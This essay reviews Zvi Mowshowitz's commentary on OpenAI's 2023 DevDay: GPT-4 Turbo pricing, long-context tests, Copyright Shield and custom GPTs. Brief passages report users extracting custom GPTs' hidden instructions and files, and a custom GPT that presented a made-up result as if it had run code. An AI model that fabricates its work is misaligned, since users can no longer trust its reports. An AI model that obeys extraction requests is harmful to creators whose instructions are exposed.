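# Zvi Mowshowitz's Analysis of OpenAI's First DevDay, November 2023

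## What OpenAI announced and how Mowshowitz responded

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, held DevDay, its first conference for software developers. It presented a cheaper version of GPT-4, its most capable language model, along with a service for building assistants and a way for anyone to set up a custom version of ChatGPT without writing code. Three days later the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published *On OpenAI Dev Day* (2023), a commentary that gives a short verdict on each announcement. Most of the verdicts are about practical usefulness. A few sentences are about danger, but Mowshowitz did not develop them into an argument.

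### Mowshowitz and his newsletter

Mowshowitz studied mathematics at Columbia University, played the card game Magic: The Gathering at the top level (he entered its Hall of Fame in 2007) and worked as a trader before becoming a full-time writer. He described how he came to write about AI to Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*. He had followed arguments about the dangers of AI for more than a decade but left the subject to others because he thought his mathematics was too weak for the theoretical work of the time. In 2020 he began writing about COVID-19, mainly to sort out his own thoughts, and found an audience. As the pandemic eased, he joked on Twitter that he would replace his weekly COVID posts with ones on AI. Readers liked the idea, and he was soon writing more than 10,000 words a week on AI.

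Those posts appear in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. Each weekly roundup starts with "mundane utility", his term for the everyday things that language models can or cannot do for people, then covers harms, new products, business deals, and finally catastrophic and existential risk. Mowshowitz published the 165th roundup in April 2026.

Mowshowitz's opinion of AI depends heavily on how capable the system is. He told Labenz that current language models were "almost entirely positive" and that most fears about their misuse were overblown. But he said that once AI systems neared and passed human intelligence, the result almost by default would be the death of everyone on Earth or the loss of human control over the future. When he had to put a probability on such an outcome, he said 50%, though he thought the exact figure mattered little because very few actions make sense at 10%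 but not at 90%. The DevDay post reflects both views. He is delighted by a longer memory for documents, and a few paragraphs later he is uneasy about agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions.

### November 2023

The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, shortly before DevDay. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agreed on a declaration that recognised both the opportunities and the risks of AI. In *On the UK Summit*, Mowshowitz was willing to call the meeting a success, partly because it produced promises of two more, in South Korea and France, but he regretted that the declaration neglected existential risk. He ranked OpenAI's safety policy second among those the big AI companies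 had submitted for the summit, behind Anthropic's, so he did not see OpenAI as unusually careless for the field when DevDay began.

The conference followed on the Monday. The next day, in Stratechery's *The OpenAI Keynote*, technology business analyst Ben Thompson described it as a tight, live show of a kind that had nearly died out. One presenter had a custom GPT text Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who held up his phone to show that the message had arrived. Thompson also praised the company for releasing products the same day rather than weeks or months later. That was largely true, but most paying subscribers had to wait for custom GPTs, and everyone had to wait for the store that would list them.

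Mowshowitz published his post on 9 November. He had split it off from that week's roundup, AI #37, which he said was still unusually long. In AI #37 he told readers to treat the DevDay post as their "top priority" and summed up the event as a set of incremental upgrades plus custom GPTs, which he called specialised "proto-agents or widgets".

Eight days later, on 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because the board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". In its headline the company called this a "leadership transition", while O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI had pushed him out. Mowshowitz's DevDay post does not anticipate any of this. He was writing about a product launch by a firm that looked stable, and readers who know what happened next have to set it aside when reading his analysis.

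### The announcements

Readers need four terms to follow the announcements. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of one, used to count and price a language model's input and output. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, so it limits the length of a document a user can ask about in one go. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which the model's information ends. For anything later, the model needs a web search or facts supplied by the user. An API is the interface through which a developer's program sends requests to a model and receives answers. Companies pay for the API to use a language model inside their own apps, while ordinary users type into ChatGPT.

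Most of the news was for the first group. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) contains these items:

- GPT-4 Turbo, a preview of a cheaper GPT-4 with a context window of 128,000 tokens, or more than 300 pages of text, and a knowledge cutoff of April 2023.
- Improved function calling, in which the model outputs a structured request and the developer's own program carries it out. One message could now yield several requests, for example to open a car window and turn off the air conditioning.
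- Closer following of instructions, and a "JSON mode" that makes the model answer in a standard format other programs can read.
- A "seed" setting, with which the model gives the same answer to the same request most of the time. This helps developers to test their software.
- Log probabilities, promised within weeks: numbers showing how likely the model rated the leading candidates for each token of its answer.
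- A new version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older and cheaper model, with a window of 16,000 tokens as standard.
- The Assistants API, a service for building assistants that keep a conversation's history and use tools.
- Image input for GPT-4 Turbo, image generation with the DALL·E 3 model, and synthetic speech in six preset voices.
- Experimental access to fine-tuning for GPT-4, that is, further training on a developer's own examples.
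- Custom Models, a small and expensive programme in which OpenAI's researchers would train a version of GPT-4 for a single organisation with billions of tokens of its own data.
- Lower prices, and twice as many tokens per minute for paying GPT-4 customers.
- Copyright Shield, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims and pay the costs.
- Two open-source releases: Whisper large-v3, which transcribes speech, and a decoder that improves images from the Stable Diffusion image generator.

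OpenAI announced fewer changes for ordinary users. *Introducing GPTs* (2023), published the same day, presented custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up with instructions, files and tools. OpenAI promised to open a GPT Store, a catalogue for publishing and finding them, later that month, but the store began to open two months after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. OpenAI also removed the menu that had made subscribers choose a mode before asking ChatGPT to browse the web, analyse data or draw a picture, so all of these now worked in one conversation.

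Observers disagreed from the start about which announcement was most important. Altman called custom GPTs the main thing, and the journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*, treated them as the main feature. Thompson thought the removal of the menu was much more important.

### How the post works

Mowshowitz quoted nearly all of OpenAI's developer announcement, adding a few sentences of his own after each passage. He was pleased with GPT-4 Turbo's more recent knowledge, its lower price, and its context window, which retook the lead from Anthropic's Claude 2. He found function calling "highly fiddly" and said he would wait for reports. In his view, such a feature is worth little until it works well enough, and then it is suddenly great. He welcomed better instruction following because it might make some processes profitable to automate.

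Mowshowitz responded most warmly to log probabilities, which OpenAI had mentioned almost in passing and suggested for features such as autocomplete in a search box. He wanted to see them in ChatGPT itself, because a single answer hides how close the alternatives came. "The distribution of possible answers is the true answer", he wrote. Presumably, his reasoning was that a model may print the same word whether it gives that word a 95% or a 40% probability, and the user should treat the two cases differently.

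Mowshowitz also commented as a customer. With Stable Diffusion, he often requested a hundred images at a time and went away while the program ran. At DALL·E 3's starting price of four cents an image, each batch would cost four dollars, which he called "actual money" but worth paying for the better quality. He liked the synthetic voices but thought they sounded oddly alike, and he asked when licensed celebrity voices would arrive. His one safety question about fine-tuning was how OpenAI would protect it against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and he said he did not know the answer.

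OpenAI put the Assistants API in the middle of its list, before images, speech and fine-tuning. Mowshowitz skipped ahead to cover "all the incremental stuff first", including the longer context window and the price cut, both of which he rated highly, then returned to the API with a "wait, what?" He seems to have been struck by the prospect of software that acts on a user's behalf. Earlier in 2023 he had written about AutoGPT, an attempt to make GPT-4 work through tasks by itself, and had seen the excitement about agents collapse. He wrote that perhaps OpenAI had made agents work better, and that anyone not "a little nervous" about that was probably making a mistake.

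After the pause, Mowshowitz turned to custom GPTs and relaxed again. He called the name horrible and confusing, since GPT already stood for the underlying models. He thought the idea was so obvious that he was sorry not to have proposed it in print. Based on OpenAI's demonstrations, he judged a custom GPT to be a configuration of a language model, not an agent, and saw no danger in it. In AI #37, from the same week, he described custom GPTs less definitely, as "proto-agents or widgets". The product was new, and he may not have settled on one description.

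The last part of the post, "Putting It All Together", discusses what the launch would do to start-ups, whether the more excited developers were right, and what Thompson had made of the keynote. Much of the text here, as elsewhere in the post, is by other people. Mowshowitz quoted developers who had already tried the Assistants API, a test by Greg Kamradt of how well GPT-4 Turbo recalled facts from long documents, and a long passage on custom GPTs by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about using AI. Mollick warned that AI systems connected to more services would be easier to misuse. After the passage, Mowshowitz added that mistakes are often silent, so users should not assume that a custom GPT has absorbed every detail of the files it was given.

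Mowshowitz had not used a custom GPT himself. On 8 November Altman wrote that demand for the new features was far outpacing expectations, and that OpenAI had not been able to give custom GPTs to all subscribers that Monday as planned. Mowshowitz said that he was swamped with work but keen to start building once he had access. He was not connecting GPT-4 to any outside services either, so his remarks on function calling also rest on OpenAI's description. He was therefore forecasting how useful the new products would be, based on an announcement, some demonstrations and the reports of early users.

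Writing quickly led Mowshowitz to make at least one mistake. Based on the presentation, he wrote that OpenAI seemed to be offering its copyright protection to ChatGPT users, and joked that such a promise could destroy the company. The written terms covered only the developer platform and ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, leaving out the millions of people with ordinary accounts. In the description of his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, he tells readers that he cannot check every fact at the pace he works and that corrections after publication are common.

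Mowshowitz took a fairly calm view of the announcements. He agreed with Thompson that the ordinary improvements (speed, price, fresher knowledge, a longer context window, features that worked together) mattered most in the short term. Some developers thought the advance enormous, but he saw a good set of upgrades. He thought custom GPTs were useful, seemed harmless, and might become very useful as people learned to build their own. Thompson suspected they might prove a dead end, while Mowshowitz expected large gains from them in time. He doubted the claims about agents because such claims had so often come to nothing, but he was also somewhat nervous that they might be true this time. This put him at odds with OpenAI, which presented its gradual move toward agents as the careful course but left open what that move would mean for safety if the agents began to work.

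## How large the advance was, and who stood to lose

McKay Wrigley, a developer, called DevDay a "1000x improvement". He had first typed 100x, then raised it because the bigger number better conveyed how he felt. He admitted that nobody could measure such a thing. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, said the same week that more had happened in AI in the past year than in the ten years before it. The start-up investor Paul Graham passed this on, adding that Wang ran "an actual AI company" and so meant it as more than a figure of speech.

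Mowshowitz was excited too, but he thought a claim of three orders of magnitude violated "the sacred trust that is numbers". He tried a more charitable reading of Wrigley, in which "ten times better" means good enough to displace an established rival. By that standard he allowed that DevDay might be ten times better, "maybe even ten times better twice". He would not multiply the two, which he thought would at best mix metaphors, and he saw no third disruption that could bring the total to a thousand. His objection holds up, because "ten times" in this sense is a threshold that a product crosses in some market. If one developer switches because searching files has become easier and another because GPT-4 has become cheaper, neither has a product a hundred times as useful.

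The measurable gains were much smaller. The context window grew sixteenfold from GPT-4's standard 8,000 tokens, the price of a typical request fell by a factor of two to three, and early testers found the model about twice as fast. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than a hundred, and multiplying them makes little sense because few requests need the whole window. Stratechery also pointed out that the underlying model was still GPT-4.

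Mowshowitz disputed Graham's reason for trusting Wang's history of the field, but not the history itself. He wrote that running an AI company is quite compatible with hype. Wang was also talking about a whole year that included the release of GPT-4, so his remark is poor evidence about a single conference.

### What GPT-4 Turbo cost

Developers had been paying $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens for the standard version of GPT-4. OpenAI priced GPT-4 Turbo at $0.01 for input, a third of the old price, and $0.03 for output, half the old price. A request with 6,000 tokens of input, about fourteen pages, and 1,000 tokens of output cost $0.24 with GPT-4 ($0.18 for input and $0.06 for output) and $0.09 with GPT-4 Turbo ($0.06 for input and $0.03 for output).

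Mowshowitz described this as "cutting the price in half". That is right for output tokens alone, but halving the whole price would have left the example at $0.12. Other practitioners gave closer figures. Generally Intelligent's *OpenAI Dev Day Announcements Ranked* put the cut at about 2.5 times and ranked the cheaper, faster GPT-4 first among the announcements. In *Weeknotes* (2023), the developer Simon Willison, who attended the conference, called the new model two to three times cheaper.

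The saving was even larger for long documents. OpenAI had charged double for a version of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window. Summarising a 30,000-token report in 1,000 tokens cost $1.92 with that version and $0.33 with GPT-4 Turbo, nearly a sixfold drop. But the larger window also allowed larger bills. A full prompt of 128,000 tokens cost $1.28 for the input alone, and a developer who sent the same document with ten separate questions paid that amount ten times.

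Altman said OpenAI had put price first and would work on speed later. Ben Thompson agreed with that order because he thought developers needed room to experiment more than they needed optimisation. He credited Microsoft for much of the price cut. Microsoft's data centres ran the same model for its own products and for outside customers, so it could afford to invest ahead of demand, which OpenAI alone could not.

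### How much of the context window worked

A long context window is useful only if the model can find what is in it. Greg Kamradt tested this within days of the launch. As Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test* describes, he inserted an out-of-place sentence into essays by Paul Graham, saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco was. Kamradt's chart, *LLM Context Length Testing*, covers fifteen text lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens and fifteen positions for the sentence, from the top of the document to the bottom. He tested the longer texts twice.

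GPT-4 Turbo's recall started to decline above 73,000 tokens. It was weakest when the sentence lay between 7% and 50% of the way through the text (the chart shows 10%). When the sentence came at the very beginning, the model found it at every length. Kamradt advised developers not to assume the model would retrieve a given fact, to send less text where they could, and to consider where they put important facts.

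Mowshowitz concluded that users should stay under the lower figure, 73,000 tokens, but that OpenAI was right to allow more. His advice was sensible, although the figure was only a rough estimate because the test used one hidden sentence, one kind of surrounding text and very few trials at each point. The safe length also depended on the task. When LangChain, which makes tools for building on language models, later hid ten facts instead of one, GPT-4 began to miss those near the start at around 25,000 tokens. The safe length for a user who needed several facts from a document was therefore much shorter than Mowshowitz supposed.

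Kamradt's test became standard but was eventually too easy for newer models. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that they scored almost perfectly on it and still became less reliable as their input grew, even when they only had to repeat words. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) calls this "deceptive saturation". That study also measured how strongly a model predicted each token of the correct answer, which tracked later performance better than the plain score did. This measure is close to the information Mowshowitz had hoped to see in ChatGPT when he welcomed log probabilities.

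Kamradt's filler was also unrelated to the hidden sentence. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) points to several studies in which models did worse when the surrounding text resembled the target, as it does in a long contract full of similar clauses. A harder test from OpenAI includes this problem. It hides eight identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, in a very long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives the scores as of March 2026. With about a million tokens of text, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in that range and 100% on texts half as long. Willison thought OpenAI might have "vanquished" one of the lasting difficulties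 with long texts. Mowshowitz's advice to stay under 73,000 tokens was good for the model he was writing about but is now obsolete.

### Rivals and start-ups

The week before DevDay, Mowshowitz had published a chart showing GPT-4 as slow and expensive, weaknesses that left an opening for competitors. He now thought OpenAI had largely closed that opening, and he told competitors to get "back to work".

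OpenAI's lead in context length lasted about two weeks. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 accepted 200,000 tokens. Kamradt tested it too, using 35 text lengths and 35 positions. Its accuracy fell as the texts got longer, so the larger advertised window did not mean users could rely on all of it.

Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to put a number of start-ups out of business, as Microsoft used to do by building other companies' features into Windows. He wrote that "it is a good thing, the new way is better for everyone", and that the founders should have planned ahead. John Gruber reacted similarly to custom GPTs, remarking in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI DevDay Keynote* (2023) that a great many AI start-ups seemed to have no purpose beyond what OpenAI now offered.

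Mowshowitz quoted a developer called Brotzky, whose team had already replaced Pinecone, a database for searching text by meaning, and LangChain's software in its product with the Assistants API. The API could search a developer's files and keep track of conversations. The change saved the team money and removed much complexity, but Brotzky said the team's needs were simple and that it did not use agents yet. Another developer, Sam Hogan, reported that a chatbot with knowledge of an entire website now took fewer than 30 lines of code.

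A blogger who had built on GPT-4 thought the talk of dead start-ups was overdone. 12 Grams of Carbon's *The Useful Part of OpenAI DevDay is the Assistants API* argues that every consumer AI business at the time depended on selling well to customers it understood, and that most of those customers had never heard of DevDay. OpenAI was unlikely to enter every niche, so a thin layer on top of its API could survive. The two views fit different companies. Pinecone and LangChain sold components to programmers, who follow OpenAI's announcements closely and can replace a component quickly. Small businesses that buy marketing copy from an AI company don't follow those announcements and can't switch as quickly.

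Mowshowitz's comparison with Windows leaves out a risk to those who switched. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers in August 2025 that it would shut down the Assistants API a year later and that they should move to a newer service. Anyone who had followed Brotzky's example and was still using the API then had to rebuild. Switching may well have been better for users in 2023, but it made them dependent on one supplier's plans.

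### GPT-3.5 against Llama

Mowshowitz was less impressed by the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and he was probably mistaken. The engineer Hamel Husain had observed that the new price, $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, was competitive with what Anyscale and Fireworks charged to run large versions of Llama, Meta's family of models that anyone can download. Husain meant the versions with about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The post compares OpenAI's prices with figures of $0.15 and $0.20 per million tokens, and Mowshowitz wrote that there was still "a factor of five or six" between them.

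If $0.15 was the input price and $0.20 the output price, the factors should be about 6.7 and 10. A better explanation is that the two figures came from different companies. Anyscale's *Pricing*, in a copy from May 2024, lists $0.15 for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and LLM Reference's *Using Llama 2 7B on Fireworks AI* lists $0.20 for the same model at Fireworks. Dividing OpenAI's $1 input price by each gives about 6.7 and 5, which is close to what Mowshowitz wrote. This reconstruction is likely but not certain, because the Fireworks price comes from a much later list.

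That would mean he compared GPT-3.5 with models a tenth of the size Husain had in mind. Anyscale (2023) charged $1 per million tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model that September. A request with 6,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would have cost 0.7 cents there and 0.8 cents with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Husain was right about the models he named.

Mowshowitz also remarked more generally that developers would use falling prices to send far more queries, and so would still care about the difference. That point does not depend on the error. The companies running open models soon cut their prices too. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Race to the Bottom* describes how they undercut one another within hours over Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Fireworks opened at $1.60 per million output tokens, Anyscale charged $0.50, and Deepinfra went down to $0.27.

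### Copyright Shield

Mowshowitz joked that OpenAI's promise to cover copyright claims could destroy the company, calling it "a very SBF-style moment". SBF is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury had convicted of fraud the week before. Mowshowitz was presumably referring to Bankman-Fried's taste for bets that look good on average but carry some chance of ruin. A promise like this can be such a bet, because it may cost almost nothing for years, until a court rules that a model's output infringes copyright and many customers submit claims at once.

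The danger was smaller than he feared, partly because the promise left out ordinary ChatGPT accounts. It also covered only "generally available features", which on a plain reading excluded GPT-4 Turbo, then a preview, and the Assistants API, then in beta. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) keep the promise but add several exceptions. Customers lose the protection if they ignore OpenAI's filters, modify the output, combine it with other companies' products, or use output they should have known was likely to infringe.

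OpenAI was also following its competitors. Proskauer's *OpenAI’s “Copyright Shield” Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI-created Content* traces such promises back to GitHub in June 2022, and Microsoft, IBM and Google had made theirs in the two months before DevDay. But the law firm considered OpenAI's promise the most expansive so far, because developers could build the API into almost anything. Anthropic announced its own version in December.

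The exceptions that protect OpenAI make the promise less valuable to customers. Runtime's *AI vendors promised indemnification against lawsuits. The details are messy* reports that none of the big vendors would explain on the record how their schemes would work. Kate Downing, a lawyer, told Runtime that the terms rely on people without legal training to apply a legal standard, and that having a lawyer review every piece of output would be impractical.

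No customer is publicly known to have called on Copyright Shield since. Copyright owners have sued OpenAI and Microsoft directly. A New York court took charge of a dozen such cases in April 2025, including suits by the Authors Guild and The New York Times (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). The main issue is whether training a model on copyrighted work counts as fair use. In September 2026 the parties asked the judge to decide it without a trial, and in the authors' case both sides had filed their final arguments by late November, according to The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

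One figure from the case bears on Mowshowitz's worry. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) quotes a filing in which OpenAI said that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversations, or 700 in every billion, reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words each time. The figure is OpenAI's own and covers only those books, but claims over output look like a small risk compared with the suits over training. If OpenAI loses those suits, it will owe the money itself, regardless of what it promised its customers.

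### Prices and models by late 2026

GPT-4 Turbo did not stay competitive for long. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a context window of a million tokens early in 2024. OpenAI scheduled the finished version of GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026 and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as its replacement. OpenAI's records give two shutdown dates for the preview that Mowshowitz reviewed, March 2026 in one entry and October 2026 in another.

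Prices per token kept falling while the models improved. The table shows the price of the same request, with 6,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, on four models. The price for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a list by the cloud company DigitalOcean, and the price for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 comes from AnotherWrapper's *GPT-3.5 Turbo vs Muse Spark 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the request |
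|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (8,000-token window) | before DevDay | $30.00 | $60.00 | $0.240 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10.00 | $30.00 | $0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.055 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | August 2026 | $1.25 | $4.25 | $0.012 |

These prices make the newer models look somewhat cheaper to use than they are. Many of them write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers pay for those tokens too, so the cost of a finished task has fallen less than the price per token. Companies also compete on how they charge for long prompts. In March 2026 Anthropic dropped its surcharge for very long prompts. Willison noted that OpenAI and Google still charged more above 272,000 and 200,000 tokens, respectively.

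No company kept the lead that Mowshowitz saw OpenAI retake in 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had near-perfect long-context scores, and it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one index of coding agents at less than half the cost per task. But on the broader Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored five points below Claude Fable 5.1 and also trailed a new Meta model.

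## Whether custom GPTs would matter

Besides lower prices and longer context windows for developers, OpenAI offered custom GPTs for people who don't write software. Altman told the DevDay audience, as quoted in Stratechery, that they could program a custom GPT "with language, just by talking to it". His example was a startup mentor that grilled founders on why they were not growing faster.

### How a custom GPT is made

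A custom GPT runs on the same model as ordinary ChatGPT. Its creator decides what the model reads before the user's first message and which tools it can use. Willison (2023), in *Exploring GPTs*, listed the parts nine days after the conference:

- A name, a picture, a short description and up to four sample questions, which a founder would see on opening the mentor.
- Instructions that apply to every conversation. The mentor's include the order to grill the founder.
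- Uploaded files, which OpenAI calls "knowledge". A mentor might have lectures on raising money.
- Built-in tools that the creator can switch on or off. In 2023 these were web browsing, image generation and Code Interpreter, which writes and runs small programs.
- Actions, which let the GPT call an outside service. With the right action, a mentor could look up a company's weekly sales instead of taking the founder's word for them.

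Willison worked out that ChatGPT splits the uploaded files into short passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches only the passages closest to the user's question. The model does not see the rest, so if the search misses a passage, the model answers as though that passage did not exist.

Willison thought actions had the most potential, though few people seemed to be using them, presumably because they were hard to set up. One of his GPTs could query the database behind his website. When he asked it for five random entries, the model wrote a database query, sent it to the site and described the results. To set this up, he reused, unchanged, a file he had written in March 2023 for ChatGPT plugins, OpenAI's earlier way of connecting the chatbot to other companies' services.

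Creators could fill in a form themselves or talk to the GPT Builder, a chatbot that filled it in for them. Willison got the Builder to print its instructions, which were to start from the creator's broad goal, suggest a name, draw a picture and then ask about the details one question at a time, updating the form after every message.

That constant updating caused trouble for Willison, who had carefully written instructions for a GPT that adds a walrus to any photograph. When he asked the Builder for a logo, it replaced his instructions with its own, and he could not get the originals back. Most of the people he talked to advised using the Builder only for a first draft, and Ethan Mollick also found that a really good GPT needed instructions edited by hand.

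### Why Mowshowitz liked them

Mowshowitz had the startup mentor GPT in mind when he wrote that custom GPTs were not agents and "don't seem dangerous". That was reasonable for the mentor, which only replied to what a founder typed, but less so for a GPT with actions, which could change something outside the conversation. He made an exception for such GPTs in passing, joking that perhaps nothing was safe once users connected their own services.

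Mowshowitz was less sure about some of OpenAI's examples, such as the "Puppy Hotline", because he could not see why ordinary ChatGPT would fail at the same job. The same objection applies to many custom GPTs, since anyone can paste instructions into a normal chat, though a custom GPT saves the user the effort of writing them again.

Mowshowitz thought this saving could be large if custom GPTs worked well enough. Programmers have a maxim that anything done three times should be automated. He suggested that custom GPTs might lower the threshold to two, or even to one if the task was not trivial. If explaining a task to ChatGPT takes ten minutes each time and setting up a GPT for it takes fifteen, the GPT saves time by the second use. People could use GPTs made by others, but he saw many advantages in making one's own if the process was easy.

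His favourite uses were in teaching. A parent could make a new GPT every day for a child's homework, or an adult could make one for an hour of learning about a topic. Authors could upload a book with a few instructions and let readers question it, as the economist Tyler Cowen had done with *GOAT*. Mowshowitz also wanted someone to try the writer Scott Alexander's idea of starting a learner on English text that gradually takes on Japanese grammar and vocabulary. With a GPT, the learner could stop to ask about anything confusing and reply in a mixture of the two languages.

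He was also right that OpenAI would keep the name, which he found confusing. The company still called the products "GPTs" on its help pages in late 2026. Ben Thompson could not decide whether the name was brilliant or a disaster, because ChatGPT was arguably a poor name too, and its success had made it seem like a good one.

### What early users found

Mollick thought custom GPTs would matter because they made prompts easier to share. He had been writing structured prompts, long sets of instructions that take a model through a task, which he regarded as programs in plain English. A teacher with a good prompt could now send colleagues a link, instead of sending the text and hoping they used it properly. Mollick thought this would help with getting good tools to people in a school or company, which he considered one of the most important problems in using AI.

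Mollick tested the file feature on an extremely complex game, uploading more than 1,000 pages of rules in seven PDFs. The GPT worked out the rules, took him through the start of the game and rolled dice to help him set up a character. He thought people would have struggled to do all that. But the GPT made up a few details and missed other points entirely. It gave no warning, and he noticed only because he was checking the rulebooks.

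This weakens the case for automating everything, because users who have to check each answer against the source lose much of the time they saved. An invented rule may do little harm in a game, but a new employee asking about a company's expenses policy could also be given an invented rule, and may not have read the policy. The trial was one person's experience with one game, so it gives no error rate.

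Willison had less success with files. He wanted a GPT that answered questions about his software and linked to the relevant documentation page. He tried several file formats but got nothing good enough to share. OpenAI had not explained how the search divided up documents, so he could not tell what to change.

He first thought custom GPTs were little more than "ChatGPT in a trench coat", the same model with some ready-made instructions. He still thought this of GPTs made only of instructions, even though the one he found most useful was of this kind. It explained the jargon in any text he pasted in, and he described it as in effect a bookmarked prompt. He changed his mind about GPTs that combined instructions with tools. He gave one of these a program that runs JavaScript, which Code Interpreter did not normally handle, and told the GPT to use it. This worked after many revisions, although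 the model sometimes produced a made-up result without running any code.

Willison also liked that a custom GPT cost him nothing when other people used it, though at first only ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscribers could do so. For his earlier projects on OpenAI's models, he had required users to bring their own paid API access because he did not want to cover their bills.

### Thompson's case for a single interface

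Thompson's doubts about custom GPTs came from the plugins that preceded them. He thought the idea behind plugins was elegant, because a language model is good with words but unreliable at exact calculation, while a conventional computer does exactly what it is told. The plugin for Wolfram|Alpha, a calculation service, supplied what ChatGPT most lacked. But few people would go to the trouble of finding a plugin in a catalogue, selecting it before starting a conversation and then waiting while ChatGPT dealt with the other service.

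Custom GPTs made this choice easier. Someone who wanted a poster could open the design company Canva's GPT instead of having to switch on its plugin, but they still had to know that Canva was the right tool. Thompson wanted ChatGPT to make that decision itself. He called this the "Universal Interface", one text box for everything, and saw the removal of ChatGPT's mode menu as the beginning of it. He argued that for the idea behind plugins and GPTs to catch on, ChatGPT would also have to choose outside tools itself, using Wolfram|Alpha whenever a conversation involved mathematics.

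In support, Thompson argued that businesses may put up with a product assembled from separate parts if each part works well, but consumers notice when the parts don't fit together smoothly and prefer whatever is easiest. Many people already used ChatGPT to look up facts despite its well-known errors, and he took this as evidence that they would give up accuracy for convenience. He expected consumers to ask for specialised tools and then not bother to use them.

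Mowshowitz suspected a dead end after seeing the model write its own tools. In a demonstration, OpenAI's Romain Huet asked an assistant for his share of a Paris rental split among four friends, plus his flights. The assistant wrote a short program that worked out the number of days, the shares and the exchange rate. A model that can do this has less need for a ready-made calculator. But code cannot replace everything an outside service provides. ChatGPT cannot get a founder's sales figures just by writing a program, for example, because someone has to connect the account that holds them.

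Letting ChatGPT choose its own tools also caused problems in 2023. Willison often asked it questions that he knew a search engine would handle badly, and it searched the web anyway. In his Twitter poll, 61% of those who had tried automatic tool choice called it "Annoying and not v. good". His followers are not typical users, but Mowshowitz had also found it usually better to avoid web browsing when he could. Willison built a GPT with every tool turned off, then discovered that OpenAI already offered one.

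Mowshowitz agreed with Thompson only about the short term. He expected custom GPTs to be valuable later even if people did not use many of them, since they might find one to three that suited them and use those all the time. He also noted that no GPT could look through the others available to a user and call the right one for each question. Such a selector would let people have their specialised setups and still type into a single box.

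The selector would have settled much of the disagreement, because Thompson's argument is strongest for tools and weaker for instructions. ChatGPT can infer from a question about a shared rental that it needs to do arithmetic, but it can't infer that a particular teacher wants pupils to get two hints before an answer. Someone has to write that instruction down once, and after that the only issue is whether the user has to remember to use it or the selector applies it automatically.

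### The GPT Store

The store opened in January 2024. *Custom GPTs abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 3 million GPTs created by then, and an estimate by the company Originality.ai that about 159,000 were active in the store a few weeks later. The rest were not necessarily abandoned, since creators could keep a GPT to themselves or share it by link, and someone who made one for a single homework assignment had no reason to publish it.

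The first figure shows that making a GPT was easy, as Mowshowitz had said. Neither figure measures how often people used GPTs or what creators earned, so neither shows whether the value was as large as he expected. Mowshowitz quoted Vivek Ponnaiyan, who had predicted a long tail like that of Apple's App Store, where a small number of products attract most users. Testing this prediction would require figures for individual GPTs.

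Willison had seen that selling custom GPTs would be difficult because creators could not keep their methods secret. A persistent user could get a GPT to reveal its instructions and at least parts of its files. He thought OpenAI's hints about sharing revenue gave people the false impression that their methods could be protected. He advised creators to publish their instructions, partly because he did not want to use a GPT without knowing what a stranger had told it to do.

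### ChatGPT learns to choose

OpenAI ended the original plugins in April 2024, according to Coursera, leaving custom GPTs as their replacement. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* describes a later feature that let people on the web version of ChatGPT type an @ sign to bring a GPT into an ordinary conversation. The GPT had access to what the user had already written, so a founder could bring in the mentor GPT halfway through a discussion of prices, but still had to remember that it existed.

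OpenAI went further with the choice of model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, turned ChatGPT into "a single auto-switching system", according to a copy of the company's release note on devicebase. This was close to what Thompson had wanted, though OpenAI kept menus. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* show that business customers were still picking GPT-6.1 Terra from a list in October 2026. People who care about cost or speed evidently want some control over which model they get.

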